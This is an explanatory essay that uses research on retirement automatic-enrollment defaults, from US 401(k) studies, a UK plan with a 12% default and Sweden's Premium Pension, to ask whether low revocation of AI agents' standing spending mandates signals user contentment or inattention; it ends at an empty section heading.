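# Automatic-Enrollment Defaults in Retirement Saving as Evidence About Standing Instructions to AI Agents

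## Automatic enrollment, agent mandates and the question that links them

Automatic enrollment puts employees into a workplace retirement plan unless they opt out. The employer chooses what share of each paycheck goes into the plan and which fund the money is invested in, and both settings stay the same until the employee changes them. Many employees leave them alone, some for years. Economists have studied this behavior for about 25 years, mostly in the United States, where payroll records show who changed what and when.

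A similar situation now arises with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a person, such as booking a trip or restocking a kitchen. A user can give an agent standing permission to spend money, and that permission lasts until the user revokes it. If few users revoke it, they may be satisfied, or they may have stopped paying attention. Retirement savers seem to be in much the same position, so the large body of research on them might also help explain how people use agents.

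### How a 401(k) plan works

The usual workplace plan in the US private sector is the 401(k), named after a section of the tax code. There were more than 720,000 such plans in 2023, with more than 80 million participants, according to the Investment Company Institute and ISS Market Intelligence's *The ICI/ISS MI Defined Contribution Plan Profile* (2026). The employer sponsors the plan and collects contributions by payroll deduction, taking the employee's contribution out of each paycheck before paying her the rest, and usually before income tax. She can choose her investments from a menu, which had 29 options in the average large plan.

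Most employers also contribute, usually through a match, which is a payment that depends on how much the employee puts in. Vanguard's *How America Saves* (2026) covers the roughly 1,300 plans for which the fund company keeps records. The most common match formula in those plans is 50 cents for each dollar the employee contributes, up to 6% of pay, but only 12% of the plans with a match use it. Vanguard administers more than 100 other formulas.

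The employee owns her contributions from the start, but she may have to wait for the employer's match to become hers to keep, or "vest." About half of the Vanguard plans with a match vest it immediately, while 22% spread vesting over five or six years. An employee who leaves forfeits whatever has not vested.

When she leaves a job, she can keep the balance in the old plan, move it to a new employer's plan or an individual retirement account (IRA), or take it in cash. Taking cash normally means paying income tax and often an extra 10% tax for early withdrawal. If she does nothing, the money may not stay in the plan. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Smaller than We Thought* that US law lets an employer cash out a departing worker's balance of less than $1,000 if the worker gives no instructions to move it.

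Under opt-in enrollment, the older way of joining a retirement plan, employees save nothing until they sign up and choose a contribution rate. Under automatic enrollment, the employer signs everyone up and puts a preset share of their pay (the default contribution rate) into a preset investment (the default fund) unless they choose otherwise. Employees can choose any rate, including zero, and any fund under either system, so the two differ only in what happens to employees who do nothing.

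Vanguard estimates that 94% of eligible employees took part in its automatic enrollment plans in 2025, against 64% in its opt-in plans. Employers that enroll automatically may differ in other ways from those that don't, so the 30-point gap may partly reflect those differences. But Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found an even wider gap in 2001, when they compared employees of a single company before and after it switched to automatic enrollment.

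### One employee, from hiring to the first deductions

A hypothetical new employee earns $50,000 a year, is paid every two weeks and joins a plan with a 3% default contribution rate. Before the first deduction, she receives a notice. It must explain her right to contribute nothing or choose another rate, and where her money will go if she picks no fund, according to the IRS's *Automatic Enrollment Requirements Under Section 414A* (2025), in which the US tax agency set out the law alongside its proposed rules. She must also have a reasonable period to act on the notice.

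If she does nothing, $57.69 of her first full paycheck, which is $1,923 before tax, goes into the plan. The same amount goes in every two weeks, for a total of $1,500 after 26 paychecks. The money almost certainly goes into a target-date fund, which moves from shares toward bonds as her expected retirement year approaches; 98% of Vanguard's automatic enrollment plans use one as the default. For 90 days after the first deduction, she can ask for her contributions back, along with any earnings. She would owe income tax on the refund but not the extra 10% tax on early withdrawals. After that, she can still stop contributing at any time, but the money already in the plan is subject to the usual withdrawal limits.

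If her employer uses the 50-cent match, it adds $750 over the year. If she had chosen 6%, she would have contributed $3,000 and her employer $1,500. Staying at the default therefore costs her $750 a year in employer money, and her payslip may not show this. She can also lose part of the match she does receive if she leaves before it fully vests. If the match vests in equal fifths over five years and she leaves after two years at 3%, she keeps $600 of the $1,500 her employer contributed and forfeits $900, ignoring investment returns.

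Her rate may also rise above 3%. Many plans use auto-escalation, which raises the contribution rate on a schedule unless the saver declines. At the same salary, a one-point rise to 4% would take her to $2,000 a year. If the rises continued to 10%, she would be saving $5,000 a year without having made any decision about it.

A 3% default is realistic for the example because it was the median for US private-industry workers in 2022, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What is automatic enrollment in savings and thrift defined contribution plans?* In 2025, 32% of Vanguard's automatic enrollment plans still started people at 3%, but 31% started them at 6% or more, up from 20% in 2016.

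### How widespread automatic enrollment is

A fair estimate is that under half of the US retirement plan market had automatic enrollment in 2022 and 2023. Using regulatory filings, the Investment Company Institute and ISS Market Intelligence found it in 43% of large plans in 2023, which typically means plans with 100 participants or more. The share was above six in ten among plans with more than $1 billion in assets and 35% among those with $1 million to $10 million. BLS counted workers instead of plans and found that 42% of private-industry workers in the most common type of plan had automatic enrollment in 2022. Vanguard's figures are higher, at 59% of its plans in 2023 and 61% at the end of 2025, but they cover only one company's clients, far less of the market than the regulatory filings. They are best used as a guide to the trend, up from 10% in 2006. Even in a plan with automatic enrollment,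 employees hired earlier may have signed up themselves, because many employers apply it only to new hires.

For most of this period employers adopted automatic enrollment by choice, with some encouragement from the Pension Protection Act of 2006. The SECURE 2.0 Act of 2022 made it compulsory for newer plans. A 401(k) set up on or after December 29, 2022 must enroll employees automatically for plan years that begin after 2024. The starting contribution rate must be between 3% and 10% of pay and rise by one percentage point a year until it reaches at least 10%, but no more than 15%. Plans older than the law are exempt, as are government and church plans, businesses less than three years old and businesses that normally employ ten people or fewer.

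Betz and Lawrence (2026) reported in *Treasury finalizes 401(k) auto-enrollment rules that could boost retirement savings* that the US Treasury and the IRS finalized the detailed regulations in November 2026. The regulations apply to calendar-year plans from 2028, and until then employers can follow a reasonable, good-faith reading of the statute. HRMorning's *Final IRS Rules Require 401(k) Auto-Enrollment for Some Current Staff* describes a provision that bears directly on how to interpret silence. At the start of the 2028 plan year, employers will have to enroll employees who became eligible before 2025, were not covered by automatic enrollment when the 2025 plan year began, and have never made an election. An employee who formally elected to contribute 0% stays at 0%. Neither kind of employee has been contributing, but the regulation treats only the 0% election as a decision.

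By late 2024, ten US states had also passed laws requiring employers without a 401(k) to enroll their workers in an IRA, according to Choi and colleagues. Several countries have made automatic enrollment national policy. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024) lists Italy, Lithuania, New Zealand, Poland, Turkey and the United Kingdom.

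The British scheme began in 2012. Employers must enroll workers who earn more than £10,000 a year, are between 22 and the State Pension age, and are not already in a qualifying plan, according to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) methodology note *Workplace pension participation and savings trends statistics* (2025). In 2012, just over 40% of eligible employees in the private sector were in a workplace pension, and by 2024 the share had reached 89%, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies report *Automatic enrolment*. Pensions Age's *AE-eligible workplace pension participation reaches 90%; opt-out rates edge higher* (2026), citing DWP's newest figures, reported that participation across all eligible employees, public and private, reached 90%, or 22.6 million people, in 2025. Opt-out rates had risen to around 11–12%. DWP's release, *Workplace pension participation and savings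 trends* (2026), still described the numbers opting out or stopping as low relative to the eligible population.

### What an agent mandate is

An agent mandate is a standing permission for an AI agent to act, usually to spend money, within stated limits. For example, a user might allow an agent to reorder groceries from two named shops, on a stored card, for up to $150 a week. Some payment protocols record the permission as a signed digital document, but an app setting can serve the same purpose. The alternative is per-action approval, in which the agent asks the user to confirm each action, such as every grocery order.

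A user can revoke the mandate, which ends the agent's permission to buy anything more, or override a single action by stopping, reversing or changing it while the mandate stays in force. She overrides the agent, for example, when she cancels Tuesday's order because she will be away. A count of revocations alone would miss a user who keeps the mandate for years but cancels an order every other week, though she is clearly monitoring the agent. Another user might revoke the mandate after one bad purchase and may never have overridden anything.

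Opting out of a 401(k) resembles revocation. Override has no close equivalent, because payroll deductions are much alike and an employee has little reason to cancel a particular one. The closest is the 90-day refund, but it returns all the default contributions made so far and is available only once, at the beginning.

### The question

If few people revoke their mandates or override their agents, does that show that they are content and still in control, or that they have stopped checking what their agents do?

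The override rate alone cannot settle this, because it equals the share of the agent's actions that the user examines multiplied by the share of those that she rejects. Suppose the agent makes 200 purchases in a year and she overrides two of them, a rate of 1%. She may have checked all 200 and disliked two, or checked only four and disliked two. In the second case, if those four were typical, she would have objected to about 100 of the 200 had she seen them all.

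Retirement saving offers cases of both kinds. Only 1% of Vanguard participants who held a single target-date fund made any trade in 2025. The fund adjusts its own mix of investments, so even an attentive owner has little reason to trade, and not trading is hardly a sign of neglect. Beshears and colleagues describe a 2001 survey of employees at a large US company, in which 68% felt that they were saving too little and 24% planned to save more in the near future, but only 3% followed through. For most of those surveyed, an unchanged contribution rate was not a sign of contentment, though the survey covered one employer and people may have answered partly as they thought they should.

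The retirement evidence can help to interpret low rates of revocation and override only if the two settings are alike in three respects.

- **Similar persistence.** In the retirement research, persistence is the share of people still at the default after a stated time. The matching figure for agents would be the share of mandates still in force, on the same terms, after a comparable time. If users turn out to revoke or rewrite their mandates within weeks, there is no inertia to explain and the comparison fails at the outset.

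- **Similar causes.** A saver might stay at 3% because changing it is a nuisance, because she keeps putting it off, because she takes the employer's number as advice, or because 3% suits her. Each of these would say something different about whether she approves. Equal persistence among agent users would carry the same meaning only if the same reasons produced it in roughly the same proportions, and one reason for doubt is that the user may have set the mandate's limits herself, whereas the employer chose the 3%.

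- **Similar consequences of not looking.** The employee on $50,000 who ignores her plan for a year loses $750 of match, but the $1,500 deducted from her pay is in an account in her own name, in a type of fund that federal rules allow as a default. The grocery mandate permits up to $7,800 of spending over the same year, in amounts and on items that the agent picks each week. If it picks badly and nobody checks, the shops have the money.

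## How long savers keep the default contribution rate

In plans with a 3% default contribution rate, between 33% and 71% of employees are still contributing 3% about a year after joining. After two to five years, the range is 22% to 64% in plans with low defaults. *Automatic Enrollment with a 12% Default Contribution Rate* (Beshears, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compiles these figures from earlier research. The figures vary partly because some researchers counted all employees and others counted only those in the plan, and because the best-known studies stopped tracking anyone who left the company.

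### One company, before and after

*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000; journal version 2001) studies a Fortune 500 health care and insurance company that changed its 401(k) rules on April 1, 1998. Before then, employees could join the plan only after a year of employment, and they had to sign up, choose a contribution rate of up to 15% of pay and divide the money among nine funds. After the change, the company enrolled new employees immediately at 3% of pay and put the money in a money market fund, which holds short-term debt and earns a low but steady return. The company still matched 50 cents per dollar on the first 6% of pay, starting after a year of employment.

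Madrian and Shea compared about 5,800 people who joined the company in the year after the change with about 4,250 who joined in the year before it. The company also opened the plan to the earlier group on the day of the change, but they had to sign up themselves. The researchers looked at the earlier group in June 1998 and the later group in June 1999, when everyone had been at the company for between 3 and 15 months. They found that 37% of the earlier group were in the plan, compared with 86% of the later group. Ending the one-year wait seems to explain little of this difference, because among longer-serving employees whom the company never enrolled automatically, participation was about 49% whether or not they had faced the full wait.

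In the later group, 76% of savers were contributing exactly 3%, a rate that only 11% of savers in the earlier group had chosen. In the later group, 75% of savers had their whole balance in the money market fund, compared with 6% in the earlier group. About 71% of the later group's savers were at both defaults. When employees who had opted out of the plan are included, 65% were at the default rate and 61% at both defaults. Only about 1% of the employees who joined before the change had this combination of rate and fund.

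Many of the people at 3%, but not all, would otherwise have saved nothing. Automatic enrollment raised participation by 48.5 percentage points, and 4.4% of the earlier group had chosen 3% unprompted. If the new rules had only brought in people who would have stayed out, about 53% of the later group would have been at 3%, but 65% were. So roughly one employee in eight would probably have joined anyway at a different rate, usually a higher one, since three-quarters of those who signed up on their own chose 6% or more.

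The share of savers at both defaults fell with length of service, from 92% among the newest employees to 57% among those with 15 months' service. That works out at about 3% of those still at both defaults leaving them each month, with no sudden movement at the one-year mark, when the match began. Employees who opted out of the plan altogether acted much faster than those who changed its terms. About 15% of new employees opted out, nearly all in their first month, and participation then stayed at around 85%.

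Persistence also varied with pay. Among employees earning less than $20,000, 71% were at both defaults, compared with 29% of those earning $70,000 to $79,000. Of the savers who had moved away from at least one default, 31% still had everything in the default money market fund, about five times the proportion among earlier joiners. This may be partly because they took the company's choice as advice.

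The 92% and 57% come from a single date, June 30, 1999, and describe different groups, recent arrivals and people who had joined more than a year earlier. Madrian and Shea had records only for people still employed at the company, so they could not tell what employees who had quit had done with their settings. Their data also did not include savings outside the company or extend beyond 15 months.

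### Up to four years at three companies

*For Better or for Worse* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2004) extended the record at the same company to 27 months and added two other companies. One was an office equipment company with about 32,000 employees, which began enrolling new employees at 2% of pay in January 1997. The other was a food company with a 3% default. Both put the money in a stable value fund, another low-risk investment.

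The table gives the share of all employees, including those outside the plan, who were contributing at the default rate.

| Months since hiring | Office equipment company (2% default) | Health company (3% default) |
|---|---|---|
| 3–5 | no data | 71.8% |
| 6–11 | 63.4% | 66.2% |
| 12–17 | 61.0% | 54.9% |
| 18–23 | 56.5% | 47.5% |
| 24–29 (health company: 24–26) | 53.3% | 41.4% |
| 30–35 | 50.3% | no data |
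| 36–41 | 48.5% | no data |
| 42–47 | 45.8% | no data |

Almost half of the office equipment company's employees were therefore still at 2% after nearly four years. For each dollar they contributed, up to 6% of pay, the company added 67 cents in its own stock. An employee earning $50,000 who stayed at 2% instead of moving to 6% would give up about $1,340 a year in matching stock.

Some of these people would have chosen 2% anyway. Among employees who had joined before automatic enrollment and had worked there equally long, 11% were at 2%. The default therefore probably accounts for about 35 of the 46 percentage points, provided the two groups were otherwise alike.

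The midpoints of the bands in the table give an exit rate of about 0.9% a month at the office equipment company and 2.6% at the health company. Employees stayed in the default fund about as long as they kept the default contribution rate. At the office equipment company, the share with everything in the default fund fell from 59% at 6–11 months to 47% at 42–47 months. At the health company, it fell from 77% at 3–5 months to 44% at 24–26 months.

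Choi and colleagues also counted savers who had kept both the default contribution rate and the default fund. They made up 38% of participants after four years at the office equipment company, 39% after 27 months at the health company and 50% after three years at the food company. The last figure is the least reliable, because it covers only employees who were at least 40 when they joined, a much smaller group.

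Federal employees in the US have left the default sooner. Beshears and colleagues cite work by Falk and Karamcheva on civilian federal workers, whose plan started them at 3%. A third were contributing 3% after 5 to 16 months, and 22% after 41 to 52 months. Among civilian employees of the US Army, the corresponding shares were 41% after 7 to 12 months and 27% after 43 to 48 months. Yet these workers had less to gain by leaving the default. Their employer matched contributions in full on the first 3% of pay and at half that rate on the next 2%, so a person on $50,000 who stayed at 3% missed $500 a year. The size of the lost match therefore cannot be the main reason persistence differs between these employers. Differences in pay, education or the ease of making a change might explain it, but the figures do not separate these factors.

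Choi and colleagues, like Madrian and Shea, relied mainly on snapshots of current staff. A snapshot shows an employee's contribution rate but not how she arrived at it. An employee who studied the options and chose 2% looks the same as one who never opened the letter, or one who raised her rate to 6% for a year and then returned to 2%.

### A default that was probably wrong for everyone

The defaults discussed so far were low, and an employee might consider 2% or 3% a sensible start. Beshears and colleagues found a more revealing case at a large UK company, which enrolled new employees at 12% of pay. The company matched none of that 12%, but matched the next 6% pound for pound. Employees could choose a lower rate, but they normally had to contribute at least 4% to stay in the plan.

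Under these rules, 12% was an odd place to stop. Each pound of pay an employee gave up added one pound to the account below 12%, but two pounds between 12% and 18%, because the employer doubled it. An employee who thought the last pound before 12% was worth saving had even more reason to save the next one, and an employee who didn't should have contributed less than 12%.

Even a person who wanted to save 12% on average could do better by varying the rate. Suppose she earns £30,000 a year. If she contributes 12% for two years, she puts in £7,200 and receives no match. If she contributes 6% in the first year and 18% in the second, she puts in the same amount, but her employer adds £1,800.

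A few employees may have had good reason to prefer 12%. Contribution rates had to be whole percentages, and to get the match, employees had to choose a rate above 12% in their first three months or during a three-week window each year, then keep it until the next window. Still, it is hard to believe that 12% suited many employees.

Of the 671 employees in the sample, 65% had opted out of the 12% default rate by their third month and 75% by their twelfth. About three-quarters of those who had opted out were contributing less than 12%. The most common choice was the 4% minimum, which 31% of the whole sample had picked, while 10% had chosen 18% and were collecting the full match.

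The same people were much slower to change their investments. After a year, 66% had never opted out of the default mix of shares and bonds. In the sample, 48% had changed the contribution rate but not the investments, and only 7% had done the reverse. So the savers did not divide simply into those who ignored their pensions and those who watched them closely. Those who changed only the contribution rate may have known roughly what they could afford to save but not how to invest it, or the default mix may have suited them.

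The quarter of employees who were still at 12% after a year earned about a third less than Beshears and colleagues estimated a person contributing 12% would typically earn. They based this estimate on employees at other rates, among whom those who contributed more also tended to earn more.

Among employees who left the 12% default, those with salaries at or below the median moved an average of 6.9 percentage points away from it, compared with 6.0 points for those above the median. This suggests that 12% was not closer to what lower-paid employees wanted, so a better fit does not seem to explain why more of them kept it. If they wanted rates farther from 12%, they had more reason to leave, but only 69% did, compared with 79% of higher-paid employees.

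People who left may have wanted different things from people who stayed, so Beshears and colleagues added an argument that does not depend on the average distance moved. It starts from three assumptions:

- Nobody's ideal rate is exactly 12%.
- A person is at least as likely to leave when her ideal rate is farther from 12% as when it is nearer.
- Two people whose ideal rates are equally far from 12% are equally likely to leave, whatever they earn.

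The share of employees who left for a rate within one point of 12% was larger among the higher-paid, and the same was true within two points and within every greater distance. Given the assumptions, this could happen only if a larger share of the higher-paid also had ideal rates within each of those distances, including the largest possible one. But everyone's ideal rate lies within the largest possible distance, so both shares must be 100% there, and at least one assumption must be false.

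Beshears and colleagues think pay probably did make a difference, because lower-paid employees found it harder to act on what they wanted. They suggest these employees may have put off the decision or lacked financial knowledge, but do not claim to have proved this. The argument treats raising and lowering contributions as equivalent, yet lower-paid employees may have been less able to go above 12% and collect the match, which would have given them less reason to leave the default. They could still have cut their contributions, though, and had a strong reason to if they could never afford enough to earn a match. The evidence supports difficulty acting on preferences as part of the explanation, but it comes from one employer and does not show how large a part.

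The study also leaves out anyone who quit the company or the plan within a year, although the data provider said that very few people opted out of the plan entirely. It does not cover what happened after month 12. The researchers had no comparison group at the same company with a lower default or no default, so they could not measure how much of the behavior was due to the 12% default itself.

### How to read a persistence curve

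The share of people who keep a default setting usually falls steeply at first and then flattens. This flattening can occur even if no one becomes more attached to the setting the longer they have it.

If every saver in a group has the same 1.5% chance of leaving the default each month, the share remaining after *t* months is 0.985<sup>*t*</sup>, which gives 83% after 12 months and 58% after 36. If instead 40% of the group leave at 10% a month and the other 60% leave at 0.5% a month, the share remaining is 0.4 × 0.9<sup>*t*</sup> + 0.6 × 0.995<sup>*t*</sup>.

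| Month | Uniform group: share remaining | Uniform group: exit rate | Mixed group: share remaining | Mixed group: average exit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.5% | 100% | 4.3% |
| 12 | 83% | 1.5% | 68% | 2.1% |
| 24 | 70% | 1.5% | 56% | 1.0% |
| 36 | 58% | 1.5% | 51% | 0.7% |

In the mixed group, the average exit rate falls from 4.3% to 0.7% a month, even though no individual's exit rate changes. The average falls because most of the savers who are quick to leave the default have already left. After three years, the slower savers make up about 98% of those who remain.

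A forecast based only on the mixed group's first year, when 68% remained, would be too low. If the same proportion stayed in each of the next two years, 31% would remain after three years, but the true figure is 51%.

The British plan with the 12% default has a curve of this shape. The share of employees at the default fell from 100% to 35% in the first three months, which implies that about 30% of those remaining left each month. It then fell to 25% over the next nine months, which implies a monthly exit rate of less than 4%. At the original pace, fewer than 2% of employees would have still been at the default after a year.

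A mix of employees who act quickly and others who act slowly could produce that pattern, but the plan's rules probably contributed. Employees who wanted the match had to act in their first three months or wait for the annual window, so some had more reason to leave the default early. The deadline cannot explain all of the early exits, because most of the people who left the default chose rates below 12%, which earned no match.

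The same arithmetic applies to agent mandates. Suppose users revoke 4.3% of mandates in the first month and only 0.7% of the surviving ones in the thirty-seventh. The remaining users may have come to trust their agents, or those inclined to revoke may already have done so. Researchers can't tell which from the revocation rates alone. They could learn more by following the same users over time and comparing people with similar habits, such as those who checked their agent's purchases equally often at the start.

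Job changes can also distort the measured share of employees at the default rate over time when researchers count only current employees. For example, a company might have 100 employees, 60 of them at the default. If 30% of those 60 and 10% of the other 40 quit over the next year, and nobody changes a contribution rate, 42 people remain at the default and 36 at other rates. The share at the default has then dropped from 60% to about 54%.

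Something like this may have happened at the health company, where lower-paid employees were more likely both to be at the default and to quit. If so, the fall from 72% to 41% overstates how many people there changed their rate. The 12% study avoids the problem by following the same 671 people for the whole year, but its results describe only employees who stayed that long.

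## What savers did when their pension fund changed or failed

A saver's choice of fund is a closer parallel to an AI agent's mandate than the choice of contribution rate. A 3% contribution rate stays at 3% until someone changes it, but a fund's manager can buy other assets, borrow money or break the rules while the saver's instruction stays the same. Similarly, the company behind an AI agent can replace the model that runs it, and a permission the user gave to the old version may then cover the new one.

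The fullest record of how savers respond to such changes comes from Sweden, which added individual investment accounts, called the Premium Pension, to its state pension in 2000. The system puts 2.5% of each worker's pay into an account, and nobody can opt out, so the saver's main decision is where to invest. At launch, savers could pick up to five of 456 funds. If they picked none, their money went into a default fund run by AP7, a government body.

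*When Nudges Are Forever* (Cronqvist, Thaler and Yu, 2018) examined every initial choice and later change by all 7.3 million savers between 2000 and 2016. (A nudge steers people's choices through how the options are presented, without forcing them.) The national records it used also cover people who left their employer, whom the early 401(k) studies lost track of.

### The campaign against the default

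The Swedish government created a default fund, then ran a large advertising campaign urging savers to build their own portfolios instead. Fund companies also advertised their own products. In his Nobel lecture, *The Evolution of Behavioral Economics*, Thaler (2017) says that most of the companies' advertisements contained little useful information, and one of his examples is an advertisement featuring the actor Harrison Ford.

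Cronqvist and Thaler (2004) reported in *Design Choices in Privatized Social-Security Systems* that two-thirds of savers chose their own funds at the launch. The workforce was about 4.4 million, so nearly 3 million people chose their own funds.

The advertising faded once almost everyone had joined, and new savers mostly stopped choosing their own funds. The share who chose was 18% in 2001, according to *Why Policy Makers Should Nudge More*, an article from Thaler's business school, Chicago Booth. It was 9.4% in 2003, according to The Decision Lab's *How default retirement funds enact long-lasting financial changes*, and 0.9% in 2016, according to the 2018 trade-press article *The lasting impact of pension nudges*.

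Cronqvist and colleagues estimated that the odds of choosing were about six times higher in the 2000 group than among people who joined in 2001 or 2002. It is hard to know how much of that gap the advertising campaign explains, because the groups themselves also differed. The 2000 group was the existing workforce, while later groups were mostly young people and immigrants, who may have had less money at stake or known less about Swedish funds.

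Savers could also choose a fund without knowing much about it. *Who Feels the Nudge?* (2016) matched a financial literacy survey of Swedish savers to their actual pension decisions. People who wrongly believed they were financially literate responded to official encouragement to take charge of their investments and were more likely to use mass-market advisers. *What Drives Member Choice in Premium Pension?* (Bruggen and Bohnke, 2017) reports a survey of 3,001 Swedes in which 68% placed themselves in the bottom three of seven categories for knowledge of the Premium Pension, as did 81% of those aged 25 to 34.

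### How often savers switched

By 2016, 27.4% of the people who started in the default fund in 2000 had moved to funds they chose themselves, according to The Decision Lab. Most of them moved in the first ten years. Only 2.9% of those who started in funds they chose themselves had moved to the default.

An exit total of 27.4% over 16 years is equivalent to a constant monthly exit rate of about 0.17%. At the American office equipment company, the share of employees with all their savings in the default fund fell by about 0.6% a month. The comparison is rough, because the American figures cover less than four years and exits usually slow over time.

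Chicago Booth points out that savers with other funds could not move their money into the default until 2009, so the 2.9% who switched did so within about seven years. Even in those years, only about 0.4% a year switched. The other 97% had not necessarily kept the funds they first bought, because a person who sold all her original funds and bought five new ones still counted as managing her own portfolio.

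Trading records give a better idea of how active they were. Thaler writes in *From Cashews to Nudges*, the published version of his lecture, that fewer than 10% of the people who chose their own funds in 2000 made a trade in an average year. Chicago Booth gives the median as one trade per year, but in that case far more than 10% of savers would probably trade in a typical year. A median of one trade over the whole 16 years would be consistent with Thaler's figure, which is probably the safer one because he worked on the study.

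These savers had set their own terms and then rarely looked at them again. An employer picks the default contribution rate, while an agent's user may write her own spending limits, but that difference alone does not mean she will keep reviewing them.

### When the default fund began to borrow

AP7's default fund began as a mixture of shares, hedge funds and private equity, and later became an index fund that tracked share prices worldwide. The government then allowed it to use leverage, which means borrowing to invest more than savers have put in. Thaler's lecture slides list the leverage as 25% in 2010, 50% from 2011 and 25% again from 2015. The timeline is slightly different in the published lecture, where the government gave permission in 2010 and the fund began borrowing in 2011.

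At 50% leverage, a fund holds 150 kronor of shares for every 100 kronor of savings. Leaving aside the cost of borrowing, a 10% rise or fall in the market becomes a 15% gain or loss. Thaler calculates that a fund run this way would have lost 82% in the financial crisis, roughly 1.5 times the market's 55% fall. A saver with 100,000 kronor would have had 18,000 left, instead of about 45,000 without leverage.

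Savers who disliked the extra risk could easily switch to another fund on the menu that was almost identical to the default but had no leverage. Yet only about 300 people in every million left the default after the change, according to *The lasting impact of pension nudges*. Thaler puts the fund's membership at 3 million in his slides and over 4 million in the published lecture, so perhaps 900 to 1,200 people moved. The count shows no rush to leave, though it probably covers a short period, since the original default savers left at an average of about 1,700 per million each month over the full 16 years.

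In his lecture, Thaler showed a chart of sales from the fund beside a chart of its leverage and joked that he could not reject the hypothesis that the savers were asleep. The sales chart would have looked much the same if the savers had been paying attention and were content with the fund.

His more serious explanation is that a default doesn't last long when people quickly find out that they dislike it, as with the standard side dish at a restaurant they visit often, but can last for decades when feedback is rare. Savers get very little feedback about leverage. A saver sees a larger gain or loss, but she can't tell how much of it comes from the borrowing unless she compares her fund with an unleveraged one. Similarly, if an AI shopping agent orders the wrong coffee, the user will notice on the day it arrives, but she may never notice if the agent starts paying 4% more than it needs to.

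### Whether staying was the sensible choice

Perhaps the default savers had no good reason to move. Their fund was cheap and spread across the world's stock markets, and Thaler says they can hardly be faulted for keeping it. He also says the decision to add leverage was, in retrospect, either lucky or brilliant.

The extra risk also has a theoretical case behind it. James Choi, who also worked on the 401(k) studies, notes in his slides that standard economic models recommend aggressive portfolios for working-age people. A young worker's largest asset is usually her future pay, which behaves more like a bond than a share, so she can take the risk of holding a lot of shares in her pension. In Choi's description of the default, savers have 125% of their money in shares until age 55, falling gradually to 42% by age 75. He adds that the Premium Pension is small compared with Swedes' other pensions.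 If it made up a tenth of a household's retirement wealth, an 82% loss would reduce the total by about 8%.

A careful saver could therefore have read about the leverage and reasonably decided to stay, but that doesn't show that savers had thought about it. The good returns came later, so they can't explain why people stayed in 2011. Savers also differ in age, wealth and tolerance for risk, so if most of them had weighed the change, more would surely have preferred the unleveraged alternative.

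Experts disagreed about the leverage. Cronqvist and colleagues thought it unlikely that informed citizens would choose a fund with 50% leverage, and recommended removing it from the default and offering it only to people who asked for it. Given this disagreement, it is hard to believe that several million savers had considered the question and nearly all reached the same answer.

A saver might instead have decided at the start to trust AP7 with such decisions, and so had no need to notice this one. The leverage episode doesn't rule that out. This is a reasonable way to delegate, but it depends on the manager continuing to deserve the trust.

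The defense is also weaker for people who chose their own funds, since they did not have the cheap default. A Stockholm University presentation summarizing earlier research describes the system's big losers as people who chose funds in 2000 and never changed them.

### The Allra scandal

The fund company Allra is a harder test because its customers had a strong reason to leave. At the start of 2017, 123,217 savers who had picked Allra from the menu had about $2 billion in its four funds, or roughly $16,000 per saver.

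In January, journalists began reporting that Allra officials had made deals that benefited themselves. *The lasting impact of pension nudges* reports that 1.4% of Allra's savers, about 1,700 people, sold in the week after the allegations.

On March 16, the auditor Deloitte reported Allra to the authorities and later resigned. The government barred new savers from the funds. A month after Deloitte's report, 32% of the savers who had been in the funds at the start of the year had left, according to Chicago Booth, and about 84,000 remained.

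The scandal clearly had an effect. Allra lost a larger share of its savers in about three months than AP7's fund lost of its original default savers in 16 years. Departures also sped up after the first week. If savers had kept leaving at that week's rate of 1.4%, only 14% to 19% would have gone by mid-April, depending on when in January the stories appeared. Official action may have persuaded people whom newspaper reports had not, or many savers may have needed a few weeks to act.

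Those who stayed may have doubted the allegations, expected the authorities to protect their money, or missed the news. The sales figures don't show which of these reasons applied. But about two-thirds of savers were still in the fund, and the argument that they stayed because it was cheap and well run does not apply here.

This suggests that a publicized failure could lead many people to revoke their AI agents' mandates and still leave most mandates in force. Delays in revoking would matter more than they did at Allra if the agent could keep spending in the meantime.

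### Target-date funds and replacement by the employer

American target-date funds are designed to shift toward bonds as retirement approaches, so a woman who joins at 30 and never touches her account will own a very different portfolio at 60. The manager announces this shift in advance, whereas a Swede who joined the default fund in 2000 had no reason to expect that it would later use leverage.

In 2025, 1% of Vanguard savers who held a single target-date fund made a trade. If that rate held every year and every trade were a complete exit, about 90% would still be in the fund after ten years, leaving aside job changes. The 1% figure excludes anyone who had moved to other investments in an earlier year, so it makes savers as a whole look more passive than they are.

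Employers sometimes replace one company's target-date funds with another's and transfer the existing balances, while leaving employees free to choose something else. If an employee does nothing, her savings move to a manager she may never have heard of.

Persistence is harder to measure when a plan replaces a fund and transfers an employee's money to the new one. A researcher who counts trades by employees will classify her as inactive, while one who counts people still in the original fund will classify her as having left. Neither method shows whether she read the notice about the transfer. A better test would compare how many employees moved their money in the months before and after a replacement, especially when the new fund charged higher fees or took more risk. Vanguard's 1% is an average across many plans, so it can't be used for that comparison.

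The same problem would arise if a provider replaced the model underlying an AI agent. The user's mandate would appear continuous in the provider's records, although the user had approved only the earlier version of the agent.

### Proposals to make savers choose again

Swedish reformers have tried to deal with old fund choices that savers never revisit. In 2016, a government inquiry proposed asking savers to confirm their earlier choices and moving those who did not reply into AP7's default, according to the Stockholm University presentation. In August 2017, after the Allra scandal, the Government of Sweden's *Pilot study of possible structural changes* considered how to make the system safer and more efficient.

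Cronqvist and colleagues also wanted some kind of restart, because many savers had probably paid no attention to their holdings for nearly two decades. The menu had grown to almost 900 funds, and they suggested cutting it to a number a regulator could monitor. They proposed an unleveraged default and perhaps two alternatives, one with leverage of up to 25% and another with 75% of its money in shares.

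Barr and Diamond (2020), in *Refining the choice architecture in the Swedish Premium Pension*, proposed a system with four parts: a default, further options from AP7, a set of index funds, and a marketplace of other funds arranged by category. The state would procure the index and marketplace funds instead of admitting most funds that applied, as it did at launch. The state would then do more of the checking of fund companies, which it is better placed to do than a saver who trades less than once a decade.

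The 2016 proposal instead gave a saver's choice an expiry date. An agent mandate could likewise lapse unless the user renewed it. But a saver who is happy with her fund may also ignore the letter, and the state would then move her money out of an investment she wanted to keep. An expired mandate would do less harm if the agent just stopped buying, though that could still harm a user who relied on it for groceries or medicine.

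## How job changes, opt-outs and later choices weaken the default

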